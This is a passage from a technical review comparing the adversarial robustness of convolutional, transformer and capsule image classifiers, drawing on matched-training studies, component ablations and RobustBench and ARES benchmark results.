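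The differences within each family are large too. RepVGG-B3, a convolutional network, has almost the same size and clean accuracy as WideResNet-101-2, yet under attack it still classified only 4.1% of its correctly classified pictures correctly. Swin behaved more like a convolutional network than like the other transformers, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its local windows and hierarchical structure. But the most robust network under AutoAttack was ViTAE-S, a transformer that also includes elements of convolutional designs, so adding convolutional assumptions to a transformer evidently doesn't have to make it fragile.

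Tang and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and changed the training recipe. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K reduced robustness under the combined attacks for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. This counts against the idea that extra pre-training explains the high robustness of the released transformers, though the effect could differ in other recipes. Strong augmentation also mostly reduced robustness. Replacing SGD with AdamW usually made ResNets less robust, but it raised the robustness of MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD. Matching recipes by family is therefore not enough, because the same change can help one convolutional network and harm another.

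### Twenty architectures trained against one kind of attack

*Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares 20 adversarially trained architectures on attacks not used in training. On CIFAR-10, every network was trained for 100 epochs with AdamW, the same augmentation and $L_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, but the networks ranged in size from 0.68 to 55.85 million parameters.

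The researchers then attacked the networks with AutoAttack at the same $L_\infty$ radius and with PGD under two other norms, $L_2$ with a radius of 1.5 and $L_1$ with a radius of 40. The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker could change 40 of the picture's 3,072 colour values by the full range, whereas the training attack made small changes everywhere. The last column of this selection shows the percentage of pictures that were still classified correctly under all the attacks.

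| Network | Type | Clean | AutoAttack, $L_\infty$ | PGD, $L_2$ | PGD, $L_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| Swin | Transformer | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
| CvT | Transformer with convolutions | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| VGG | Convolutional | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
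| ResNet | Convolutional | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| ResNeXt | Convolutional | 87.1 | 42.7 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 12.2 |

The convolutional networks did better against the kind of attack they had trained on, and most of the transformers did better against other kinds. Size doesn't explain this, because ResNeXt and ViT show the same reversal and both have between 9 and 10 million parameters. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit the training attack. The two families overlap, however, since VGG slightly beats Swin on the combined attacks and CvT does worst of all 20 models. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ figures come from PGD alone, so a stronger attack might lower some of them.

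Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that self-attention is not the main cause. CoAtNet is a network with four stages, each of which can use convolution or attention. When three stages used attention, 30.3% of pictures survived all the attacks, compared with 27.6% when all four used convolution. The lower figure is still nearly twice ResNet's, so most of CoAtNet's advantage over ResNet remains without attention.

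The other experiment changed the size of the squares that a transformer cuts the picture into. PVTv2 normally used squares of 4 by 4 pixels here. With single pixels, its clean accuracy rose to 87.5% and its AutoAttack accuracy to 46.6%, close to ResNet's figures, but its accuracy under the $L_1$ attack fell from 46.1% to 24.8%. A transformer can therefore acquire much of a ResNet's strength and weakness while keeping its self-attention. Liu and colleagues think this happens because smaller squares make the network more local, and local features fit the training attack more closely.

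They also offer a theory based on sparse weights, meaning that most of a network's weights are close to zero. For a linear classifier whose weights have an $L_p$ norm of at most Θ, adversarial training at radius ε on $n$ pictures with $d$ input values raises a standard bound on the gap between training and test performance by up to

$$\varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $p=2$, this term grows with the square root of $d$, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Under the $p=1$ constraint, which favours sparse weights, it does not grow with $d$. Liu and colleagues found that PVTv2 and CoAtNet had the sparsest weights and that attention layers were sparser than convolutional ones.

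However, the theory fits the main result poorly. The bound applies to new images under the attack used in training, where the convolutional networks were ahead, but not to attacks that use another norm. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet to have sparser weights, its accuracy on the combined attacks improved by only about two points, while some transformers led it by 10 to 20 points.

### How far the results conflict

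Much of the disagreement between Bai and colleagues and Tang and colleagues comes from the type of training. On undefended networks at a radius below one grey level, both groups found transformers more robust. Bai and colleagues based their conclusion that transformers are no more robust on adversarially trained networks at 4/255, a radius at which undefended networks have no accuracy left to compare. They did not test an undefended ResNet-50 with GELU, so the activation function might also explain the small-radius gap.

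Tang and colleagues also ran adversarial training at 8/255 and found that it worked better for transformers. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, while ViT-B/16's fell only from 66.6% to 60.1%. But ViT-B/16 started low because its recipe lacked augmentation, and the adversarial perturbations may have partly compensated for that lack. Training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy to 70.0%. With the full DeiT recipe, similar training at a much smaller radius lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 75.1% to 74.7%. Training with that recipe on perturbed images alone failed to converge, much as it had for Bai and colleagues.

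The choice of attack matters most for undefended networks. Tang and colleagues found ViT more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at a radius of half a grey level but less robust at two. The reversal between DeiT and ResNeXt may not be real, because PGD seems to have overstated robustness at the larger radius. Label smoothing raised MLP-Mixer's PGD score at that radius from 0.2% to 8.3%. But under the full set of attacks at the middle radii, a Mixer trained with label smoothing still correctly classified only 0.1% of the pictures it had got right without an attack. The full set includes attacks in other norms, so this comparison is only suggestive.

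The dataset is the most likely reason that Bai and colleagues found a tie while Liu and colleagues found a convolutional lead under AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, far fewer than ImageNet, and transformers depend more on large training sets. Liu and colleagues also trained a ViT and a ResNet on ImageNet, where the ViT's lead on the combined attacks shrank from 15 points to under five (24.77% against 20.08%).

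### Newer comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly. They added 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10 and trained ViT-B/2, a transformer that divides each image into squares of 2 by 2 pixels. Its accuracy against 40-step PGD at 8/255 was 56.9% in a shorter run with only real images, and 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every real one.

The transformer's competitor was WRN-70-16, which has about three times as many parameters and is a wide residual network, a type that had long led the public leaderboard. Both were trained on the same synthetic data with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions for clean and perturbed pictures. After 2,000 epochs, the transformer had 71.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the convolutional network 70.69%.

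The transformer's lead of 0.62 points is no larger than the effect of tuning. Wu and colleagues tuned the weight of the TRADES penalty for the transformer, and its robust accuracy ranged from 70.69% to 71.31% across the five values they tried. It was 70.98% at the value previously found best for WideResNets. The result shows that a transformer can match a much larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10 if it has enough data, but it does little to show that the transformer is more robust. A larger transformer later reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, but that experiment did not include a convolutional network trained for as long.

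*EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for robust training, reports that an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 4.30 points of robust accuracy and 1.33 points of clean accuracy. The paper describes the models as matched only in size, so the training recipe or the activation function could explain the gap. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, using ReLU was enough to lower ResNet-50's robust accuracy by twice the 4.30-point gap.

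A search found no matched comparison from 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained against the same $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. But ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule with SGD, while ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

Searches also found no experiment that trains convolutional, capsule and transformer networks and attacks all three. Gu's thesis comes closest, but it attacks capsule networks with small perturbations and transformers with patches, in separate chapters.

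Comparing capsule networks with ViTs through the ResNet baselines of separate studies does not work either. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet kept ten points more accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18 in Gu and colleagues' vote-attack study, apparently at the same radius. This difference between the ResNets is larger than the eight points between Liu and colleagues' ResNet and ViT, and far larger than the gap between Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18 and capsule network. Anyone running a three-way experiment would also have to decide whether the capsule network's special loss and reconstruction network belong to the architecture or to the training recipe.

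## Experiments that change one component at a time

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ in their first layer, activation function, normalization and how they move information across the image. Even after matched training, researchers can't tell from a gap in robustness between them which of these differences matters. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component, retrain the network and measure how its robustness changes. If everything else stays the same, including size and training recipe, the change comes from that component.

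However, changing one component shows its effect only in the network tested. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, adversarially trained several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The original kept 28.1% accuracy under attack. Using a first layer that splits the image into separate squares, as a transformer does, gave 27.4%, and replacing ReLU with GELU alone gave 29.6%. If these effects simply added up, making both changes would give 28.9%, but it gave 33.4%, a 4.5-point difference due to the interaction between them. Testing ten components one at a time takes eleven networks, while testing every combination takes 1,024, so most studies measure few interactions.

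### Capsule components on distorted digits

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu and colleagues list five differences between the 2017 capsule network and an ordinary convolutional network: the vote matrices, dynamic routing, squashing, the loss on capsule lengths and the reconstruction network.

Their main test repeats the experiment that gave capsules their reputation. The networks train on MNIST digits placed at random on a black 40-by-40-pixel background. They then classify AffNIST, a set of digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared by up to 45 degrees, rescaled by up to 20% and shifted by up to eight pixels. Training stops when a network reaches about 99.22% accuracy on undistorted digits, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

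| Network | Parameters (millions) | AffNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 | 66 |
| Capsule network | 13.5 | 79 |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 | 81.81 |
| Capsule network with shared vote matrices | 7.5 | 89.03 |
| Capsule network with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 | 93.21 |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11 |

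The simplified capsule networks come from an earlier paper by Gu and Tresp, *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019). Removing routing adds 2.8 points when each position has its own vote matrices and 4.2 points when the positions share them. Sharing the matrices adds 10 points with routing and 11.4 without. The two changes interact only slightly, and sharing clearly has a larger effect than removing routing.

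With separate matrices for each position, the network can't reuse at one position what it learned at another. Rotating or shearing a digit moves strokes to positions where the training digits rarely had similar strokes, so the matrices there have learned little about them. With shared matrices and no routing, the network averages the votes over all positions, so a stroke's position matters much less. Gu and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to global average pooling.

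They suggest that routing does harm because an equally weighted average collects information from the whole picture better. Marchisio and colleagues argue more specifically that the vote matrices can learn false relations between parts and a wrong label, and that routing then amplifies these along with the correct ones.

In the original comparison, the capsule network had 9-by-9 kernels and the convolutional baseline had 5-by-5 kernels. With 5-by-5 kernels, the capsule network's accuracy on distorted digits fell to 70.34%, only four points above the baseline, though its accuracy on undistorted digits also fell by about a point. Gu and colleagues attribute the original gap to kernel size. Kernel size can't be the whole explanation, because going from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5 kernels raised the capsule network's accuracy by nine points and the baseline's by only 1.5.

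Another set of ablations started from the best capsule version, trained without early stopping to 93.55% accuracy, and changed one component at a time. Removing the reconstruction network made almost no difference (93.49%), and replacing the capsule loss with ordinary cross-entropy helped slightly (94.67%). Removing squashing reduced accuracy to 80.42%, as much as using separate vote matrices did. So squashing, which can flatten the gradient an attacker uses, also helps the network train.

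### The same components on other tasks

Sharing the vote matrices has the opposite effect on overlapping digits, where the network must classify two digits laid over each other. The full capsule network's accuracy was 93.26%, which fell to 90.07% without routing and to 86.44% with shared matrices. Global pooling loses the positions that help to separate the digits. Still, a convolutional network with large kernels and fully connected layers instead of global pooling scored 97.11% on this task, compared with 95.18% for the capsule network.

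Gu and colleagues also measured how compactly a network represents a property such as rotation. They rotated a digit, recorded how much each of the $n$ numbers in the correct class's vector varied, and divided each variance by the total to get shares $p_i$. The score is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log(n\,p_i),$$

which is zero if all the numbers respond equally and $\log n$ if only one responds. For rotation, the capsule network scored 0.0031, and the same network without routing scored 0.0325. Routing therefore makes the representation less compact, but both scores are tiny. A capsule of 16 numbers could reach about 2.8.

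### What the capsule ablations imply about attacks

Gu and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of this study. They write that the arms race between attacks and defences makes it difficult to reach a solid conclusion. AffNIST accuracy doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because a network could correctly classify images under nearly all random distortions and still misclassify any picture after a very small, deliberately chosen change.

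The ablations undermine one argument for capsule networks, that their ability to handle new viewpoints should also help them resist attacks. A small convolutional network with global pooling handles new viewpoints better than they do, but it could also be easier to attack, since pooling makes it more shift invariant, which can shrink the margin.

When Marchisio and colleagues removed routing from DeepCaps on CIFAR-10, the network became easier to attack with PGD, but its accuracy on shifted, rotated and rescaled images rose from 78.66% to 79.86%. The rise is small, but the experiment does not support using distortion tests as a substitute for attacks.

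### Convolutional stems after ordinary training

Much of this work on transformers concerns the stem, the first layers that turn pixels into features. The usual stem, here called a square stem, converts each square of the image separately. A convolutional stem uses overlapping windows, usually in several layers, and so brings more of a convolutional network's locality into the transformer.

Shao and colleagues attacked a hybrid version of ViT-B/16 that takes its tokens from the feature maps of a ResNet-50. The hybrid had higher clean accuracy than the plain transformer (84.0% against 75.7%), but under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001 it kept only 27.7% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for the plain transformer. The gap was much smaller under PGD, with 45.5% for the hybrid and 48.9% for the plain transformer. T2T-ViT-14, a transformer that repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before its main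 blocks, kept 12.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.1% for ViT-S/16. They conclude that modules for learning local structure improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness.

However, these released checkpoints differ in more than the stem. ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters as T2T-ViT-14 and, unlike T2T-ViT-14, was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. DeiT-S/16 is a fairer comparison because it has 22 million parameters, the same as T2T-ViT-14, and no such pre-training. It kept 30.2%, which reduces the gap from 35 points to 17.

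The two ViT-B/16 checkpoints are better matched, since both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. But changing the recipe alone can move a ViT-B/16 by up to 39 points at this radius, so the 12-point drop may not come from the stem. The hybrid's gain of more than eight points in clean accuracy also looks large for a change of stem. And a ResNet-50 is a complete convolutional network trained to extract its own features, which makes it much more than a stem.

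### Convolutional stems in adversarial training

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, came much closer to a true ablation and found the opposite effect. They replaced ViT-S's square stem with four small convolutional layers. Each layer halves the picture's width and height, so the transformer still receives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. The change adds 3.3% to the parameters and 8.1% to the computation. They made a similar change to ConvNeXt-T, whose stem uses squares of 4 by 4 pixels, and to Isotropic ConvNeXt-S. They trained every network against perturbations of 4/255 and tested each one with AutoAttack at the same radius on 5,000 pictures.

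The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the square stem first and the convolutional stem second. Each row adds one change to the training in the row above.

| Adversarial training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 37.1 / 37.6 | 31.7 / 33.5 | 31.8 / 34.4 |
| Starting from a network trained on clean pictures | 41.6 / 42.2 | 38.9 / 41.8 | 39.1 / 44.3 |
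| Strong augmentation | 46.5 / 47.5 | 38.5 / 42.1 | 39.2 / 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 / 49.5 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 44.0 / 48.1 |

The convolutional stem helps in all twelve comparisons. The gain is 2.6 to 5.2 points for ViT-S but only 0.5 to 1.0 for ConvNeXt-T. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so no single ConvNeXt result is strong evidence, though all four are gains. InternImage, a newer convolutional network, had the same robust accuracy (47.0%) with a square stem as with its usual convolutional stem.

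One flaw in the comparison is that the networks with convolutional stems had extra training on clean images. No released checkpoints had these stems, so Singh and colleagues took the released weights for the rest of the network, added a new stem and trained for another 100 epochs. The extra training can't explain the results in the first row, where all networks started from random weights. ViT-S also improved with a new stem and no extra clean training, with robust accuracy rising from 39.2% to 43.3%.

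Gains were larger against attacks in norms that the networks had not trained against. After 300 epochs, the convolutional stem raised the accuracy of ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4% against $L_2$ perturbations of size 2, and that of ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4%. There were exceptions, such as the larger ViT-B, where the stem raised accuracy against the training attack from 50.0% to 52.6% but lowered it against $L_1$ perturbations from 33.1% to 31.2%.

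The effect of a convolutional stem also depends on its design. When Singh and colleagues shrank the picture faster, using two layers with 7-by-7 kernels that move four positions at a time, ViT-S gained only 0.1 points against the training attack. But its accuracy under the $L_1$ attack was 33.2%, compared with 27.0% for the four-layer stem and 16.5% for the square stem.

The same table also tests self-attention more directly. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S divides the image into the same patches as ViT-S and is almost the same size, but its blocks use convolution instead of self-attention. With patch stems, the two networks differ by at most 0.7 points in either direction. With convolutional stems, ViT-S leads by 0.9 to 2.5 points. When trained from random weights, ViT-S did far better against the $L_2$ attack, which was not used in training (35.5% against 20.8%), but after the full training its lead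 was only 0.9 points. So under this kind of adversarial training, replacing convolution with self-attention changes robust accuracy less than changing the stem of ViT-S does.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt was developed by changing a ResNet in small steps. Croce and Hein made the same changes and adversarially trained each version for 16 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255, starting from weights trained on clean images. They then tested each version on 1,000 images with AutoAttack's two variants of PGD.

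Each row below includes all the changes in the rows above it. Depthwise convolutions apply a separate kernel to each feature map instead of combining maps. An inverted bottleneck makes the middle of each block wider than its ends, and Layer Scale multiplies each block's output by learned factors.

| Change | Clean | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | Gain in $L_\infty$ | $L_2$, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | – | 16.7 |
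| Square stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | −0.7 | 35.4 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 64.4 | 33.4 | +6.0 | 37.6 |
| Depthwise convolutions and wider layers | 64.6 | 35.0 | +1.6 | 38.2 |
| Different number of blocks per stage | 66.3 | 35.5 | +0.5 | 39.3 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 66.0 | 33.3 | −2.2 | 28.9 |
| Fewer activations and normalizations | 64.6 | 31.5 | −1.8 | 37.0 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 62.6 | 34.0 | +2.5 | 39.2 |
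| Separate layers for downsampling | 64.1 | 34.4 | +0.4 | 37.7 |
| Remaining changes except Layer Scale | 65.2 | 36.5 | +2.1 | 36.7 |
| Layer Scale, giving ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | +1.4 | 29.5 |

Together, the changes add 9.8 points without any self-attention, but how much each one contributes depends on the order in which they are made. If GELU comes before the square stem, GELU adds 1.5 points instead of 6.0, and the stem adds 3.8 instead of losing 0.7. With 1,000 images and apparently one training run per version, differences of one or two points could also be noise.

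The larger effects persisted in longer training. After 100 epochs, ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7%. Adding the square stem and depthwise convolutions raised this to 44.0%, close to ConvNeXt-T's 46.2%.

Here a square stem improves a convolutional network, whereas Singh and colleagues improved their networks by removing one. The results are compatible because ResNet-50's original stem is a different kind of convolutional stem, with a single 7-by-7 layer followed by max pooling. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested all three kinds on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Under 10-step PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 30.59% with the original stem, 31.68% with a square stem, and 33.08% with a convolutional stem without max pooling.

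Peng and colleagues kept windows of 4 by 4 pixels but moved them fewer pixels at a time, so the windows overlapped more and the image shrank less. Robust accuracy rose steadily, from 31.68% without overlap to 33.20% with the most overlap. Singh and colleagues found almost no benefit from overlap alone in ConvNeXt-T, where 7 by 7 windows moved four pixels at a time gave 46.6% robust accuracy, compared with 46.5% without overlap. The number of layers or the rate of shrinking may matter more in that model.

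Peng and colleagues also found that a change can add less when it is combined with others. The better stem added 2.49 points by itself, and widening the stem added another 1.47 in a separate test. After they rebalanced the network's depth and width, both changes together added only 1.03 points. They repeated the training with three seeds, and the variation between runs was far too small to explain this drop.

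Two of their other ablations concern ideas borrowed from transformers. Using one activation per block instead of three, as ConvNeXt does, lowered robust accuracy to 24.84%. Robust accuracy also fell at that step in Croce and Hein's path. Adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks, the attention-like blocks in SEResNet50, raised robust accuracy by 2.05 points, although they also add some parameters.

The square stem's most striking effect in Croce and Hein's path is on the $L_2$ attack, where it doubled ResNet-50's accuracy. They conjecture that working on separate squares brings the two norms closer together. For an input with $d$ values,

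$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ is about 388 for a whole ImageNet image but only about 7 for a 4×4-pixel patch with three colour channels. With the smaller factor, training against one norm might protect better against the other. Singh and colleagues' later results count against this explanation, since their overlapping stems protected even better against $L_2$ attacks. They leave the reason open.

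### Why the effect may depend on the training

Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps classify clean images, even one that a perturbation can easily alter. A convolutional stem makes fine local patterns such as edges easier to learn. If some of these patterns are useful but fragile, the stem will raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as Shao and colleagues found. Adversarial training penalizes fragile features directly, so the network can use the stem's extra flexibility to learn features that survive an attack.

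The stem may also make training easier. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional stems made ordinary training of transformers more stable and less sensitive to the choice of optimizer. Adversarial training is harder, so the stem should help it more. The stem helped ViT-S most and ConvNeXt-T, which is easier to train, least. It also raised ViT-S's clean accuracy after 300 epochs of adversarial training from 69.2% to 72.5%. After ordinary training, by contrast, their networks with convolutional stems were 0.5 to 1.1 points less accurate than those with square stems. Slow learning can't fully explain the benefit, though, because the stem still raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points after 300 epochs.

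Other studies with ordinary training also favour coarse stems, but they did not test adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues gave convolutional networks square stems and found that larger squares improved results on distribution-shift benchmarks but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that larger stem kernels resist Gaussian noise better, and proves that the noise the stem passes on falls with the square of the kernel's width.

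The noise result doesn't apply to attacks. Averaging $k^2$ pixels divides the variance of independent noise by $k^2$, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ radius of ε can shift every pixel by ε in the same direction, which shifts the average by ε regardless of kernel size.

Shao and colleagues' experiment differs from Singh and colleagues' in stem and attack radius as well as training. Shao and colleagues compare a whole ResNet-50 against a square stem at a radius of 0.001, while Singh and colleagues compare a few small layers against a square stem at 4/255. Either the stem or the radius could by itself reverse the sign of the effect. Separating these factors would require testing the same two stems, each with ordinary and adversarial training, at both radii. Singh and colleagues already had most of the networks for this, since they first trained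 their convolutional-stem models on clean images, but they report only clean accuracy for those models.

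## Benchmarks of adversarially trained networks

A leaderboard collects networks from many research groups, each aiming for the highest robust accuracy, whereas an ablation compares a handful of networks that one group trained. The most widely used leaderboard for adversarial attacks is RobustBench. Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on it for the census in *VanillaBench*.

RobustBench has four tracks for adversarial perturbations. Two use CIFAR-10, one with an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and one with an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. The other two use an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, on 10,000 test images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet. Because networks within a track get the same evaluation, their results are easier to compare than results from separate studies.

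In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only networks that have generally non-zero gradients with respect to the image and that use no randomness or optimization loop when they classify a picture. They argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy found by any known attack. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its features. Under AutoAttack, the MeanSparse version of the leading CIFAR-10 network reached 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the original. A version of PGD that approximated the added operation when computing gradients then lowered the figure to 73.10%, so the apparent gain was probably due to gradient masking. Another entry, which has a neural ODE block, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%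 when the evaluation also included perturbations computed on the network it was built from. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack accuracy alone and so still puts MeanSparse first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Clean accuracy does not affect the ranking. Bunzel found that the robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than the same or closely related architectures after ordinary training.

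### CIFAR-10

The table shows selected RobustBench entries for the $L_\infty$ track. The top-ranked network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first, and a month later Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

| Rank | Network | Parameters (millions) | Additional training images | Robust accuracy (%) |
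|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 300 million synthetic | 71.59 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69 |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 20 million synthetic | 67.31 |
| 38 | WideResNet-34-20 | 185 | None | 58.09 |
| 44 | XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 104 | Yes, not synthetic | 57.58 |

The leaderboard does not list parameter counts. The WideResNet counts follow from the depth and width in the model names, and the XCiT-L12 count is for its standard ImageNet version. XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between features instead of between tokens.

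Convolutional networks dominate this track. Only three of the 98 robust models are transformers. All three are XCiTs from a single 2022 paper, and they rank 44th, 46th and 57th. The $L_2$ track has no transformers. On CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 ranks ninth. No capsule network appears in any track.

The transformers' low ranks are probably due more to training data than to architecture. Each of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries used at least 20 million synthetic images, and the XCiTs used none. The best network trained without additional images, a WideResNet, is only half a point ahead of XCiT-L12. This difference in data is hard to see on the leaderboard because its "extra data" column treats synthetic images inconsistently. The leading network used 300 million synthetic images and is not marked as using extra data, but the MeanSparse version of the same network is.

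A transformer trained on synthetic images does much better. The ViT-L/2 that Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard. It also beat the best listed results on CIFAR-100 (44.07% against 42.66%) and in the $L_2$ track (86.06% against 84.97%). But RobustBench does not list it, so anyone who compares architecture families using only the leaderboard would pick the wrong one as the most robust.

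A leaderboard shows the best result anyone has submitted for each architecture family. If AutoAttack has measured it correctly, that result is a lower bound on what the family can achieve. With 95 convolutional entries and three transformers, the leaderboard provides little evidence about whether transformers could have done as well with the same effort.

That problem is worst for capsule networks. Gu and colleagues' adversarially trained capsule network had 43.65% accuracy under their vote attack, which would place it around 80th on the RobustBench leaderboard if AutoAttack didn't lower that figure. Their ResNet-18 did about equally well, but a ResNet-18 trained with 10 million synthetic images has 55.54% on RobustBench. Much of the capsule network's gap to the top models may therefore come from its training recipe, and the leaderboard has no capsule network trained with a better one. It's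 also unclear whether the organizers would accept one, because dynamic routing runs a fixed number of passes for each image and they might count that as an optimization loop.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software lists 14 robust transformers, 14 robust convolutional networks and one robust combination of the two. The top three models are all versions of Swin-L, a transformer, and the first has 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best convolutional network, a ConvNeXt-L, is fifth with 58.48%. Both architectures have just under 200 million parameters. The combination is fourth and has the highest clean accuracy (81.48%, compared with 78.62% for the top model).

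Wu and colleagues note that WideResNets lead on the small datasets and transformers on ImageNet, and take this as a sign that transformers outperform convolutional networks when they have enough data. The ImageNet ranking is only weak evidence for this, since ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, is barely a point behind. The convolutional networks that do badly on ImageNet are mostly older ResNets with older training recipes.

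Training recipes make a very large difference on this leaderboard. Swin-B appears four times, with robust accuracies of 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%. Three ResNet-50 entries range from 26.24% to 34.96%. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 ImageNet models in the census as using no extra data, but this count relies on a kind of label that is inconsistent on CIFAR-10.

Comparisons between networks of similar size from the same paper are more useful. Two such pairs come from ARES, a 2023 benchmark whose developers adversarially trained several architectures. Two more come from Singh and colleagues, whose networks all have convolutional stems.

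| Trained by | Transformer | Convolutional network | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Swin-L, 59.56% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% | 1.08 |
| ARES | Swin-B, 56.16% | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% | 0.34 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B, 54.66% | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14% | −1.48 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S, 48.08% | ConvNeXt-T, 49.46% | −1.38 |

None of the four gaps between ConvNeXt and a transformer exceeds 1.5 points, and their direction changes with the recipe and the kind of transformer. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, though the differences are somewhat more precise because both networks were tested on the same pictures. ConvNeXt-T is about a quarter larger than ViT-S. In these pairs, Swin is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt and ViT slightly behind. Shao and colleagues found the reverse for undefended networks at a radius of 0.001, where Swin was far more fragile than ViT.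 Adversarial training evidently removes whatever made Swin fragile there.

### The ARES models

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and colleagues tabulate four ARES models. They chose the models to compare robust networks with human judgements, not to compare architectures. All four were trained on three-step PGD perturbations of 4/255, and the accuracies below come from the same 1,000 ImageNet images.

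| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

This table could support either family, depending on which models one compares. ConvNeXt-L is 10.4 points more robust than ViT-B/16, but it has 2.3 times as many parameters. Swin-L is 20.1 points more robust than ResNet-101, but it is more than four times as large and was trained on a longer schedule with a different recipe. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a longer schedule alone added two to five points.

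Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are the only fair comparison in the table, since they match in size and training schedule. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, which is not much larger than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on each figure. On the 5,000 images RobustBench uses, the same checkpoints are only 1.1 points apart.

Comparing ViT-B/16 with the ARES versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B is more informative because all three are about the same size. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B score 56.16% and 55.82% on RobustBench, at least six points above ViT-B/16's 49.7%. RobustBench's larger test set probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two large models scored lower on it than on the 1,000 images. Swin-B's score is therefore much closer to that of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, than to that of ViT-B/16, a fellow transformer.

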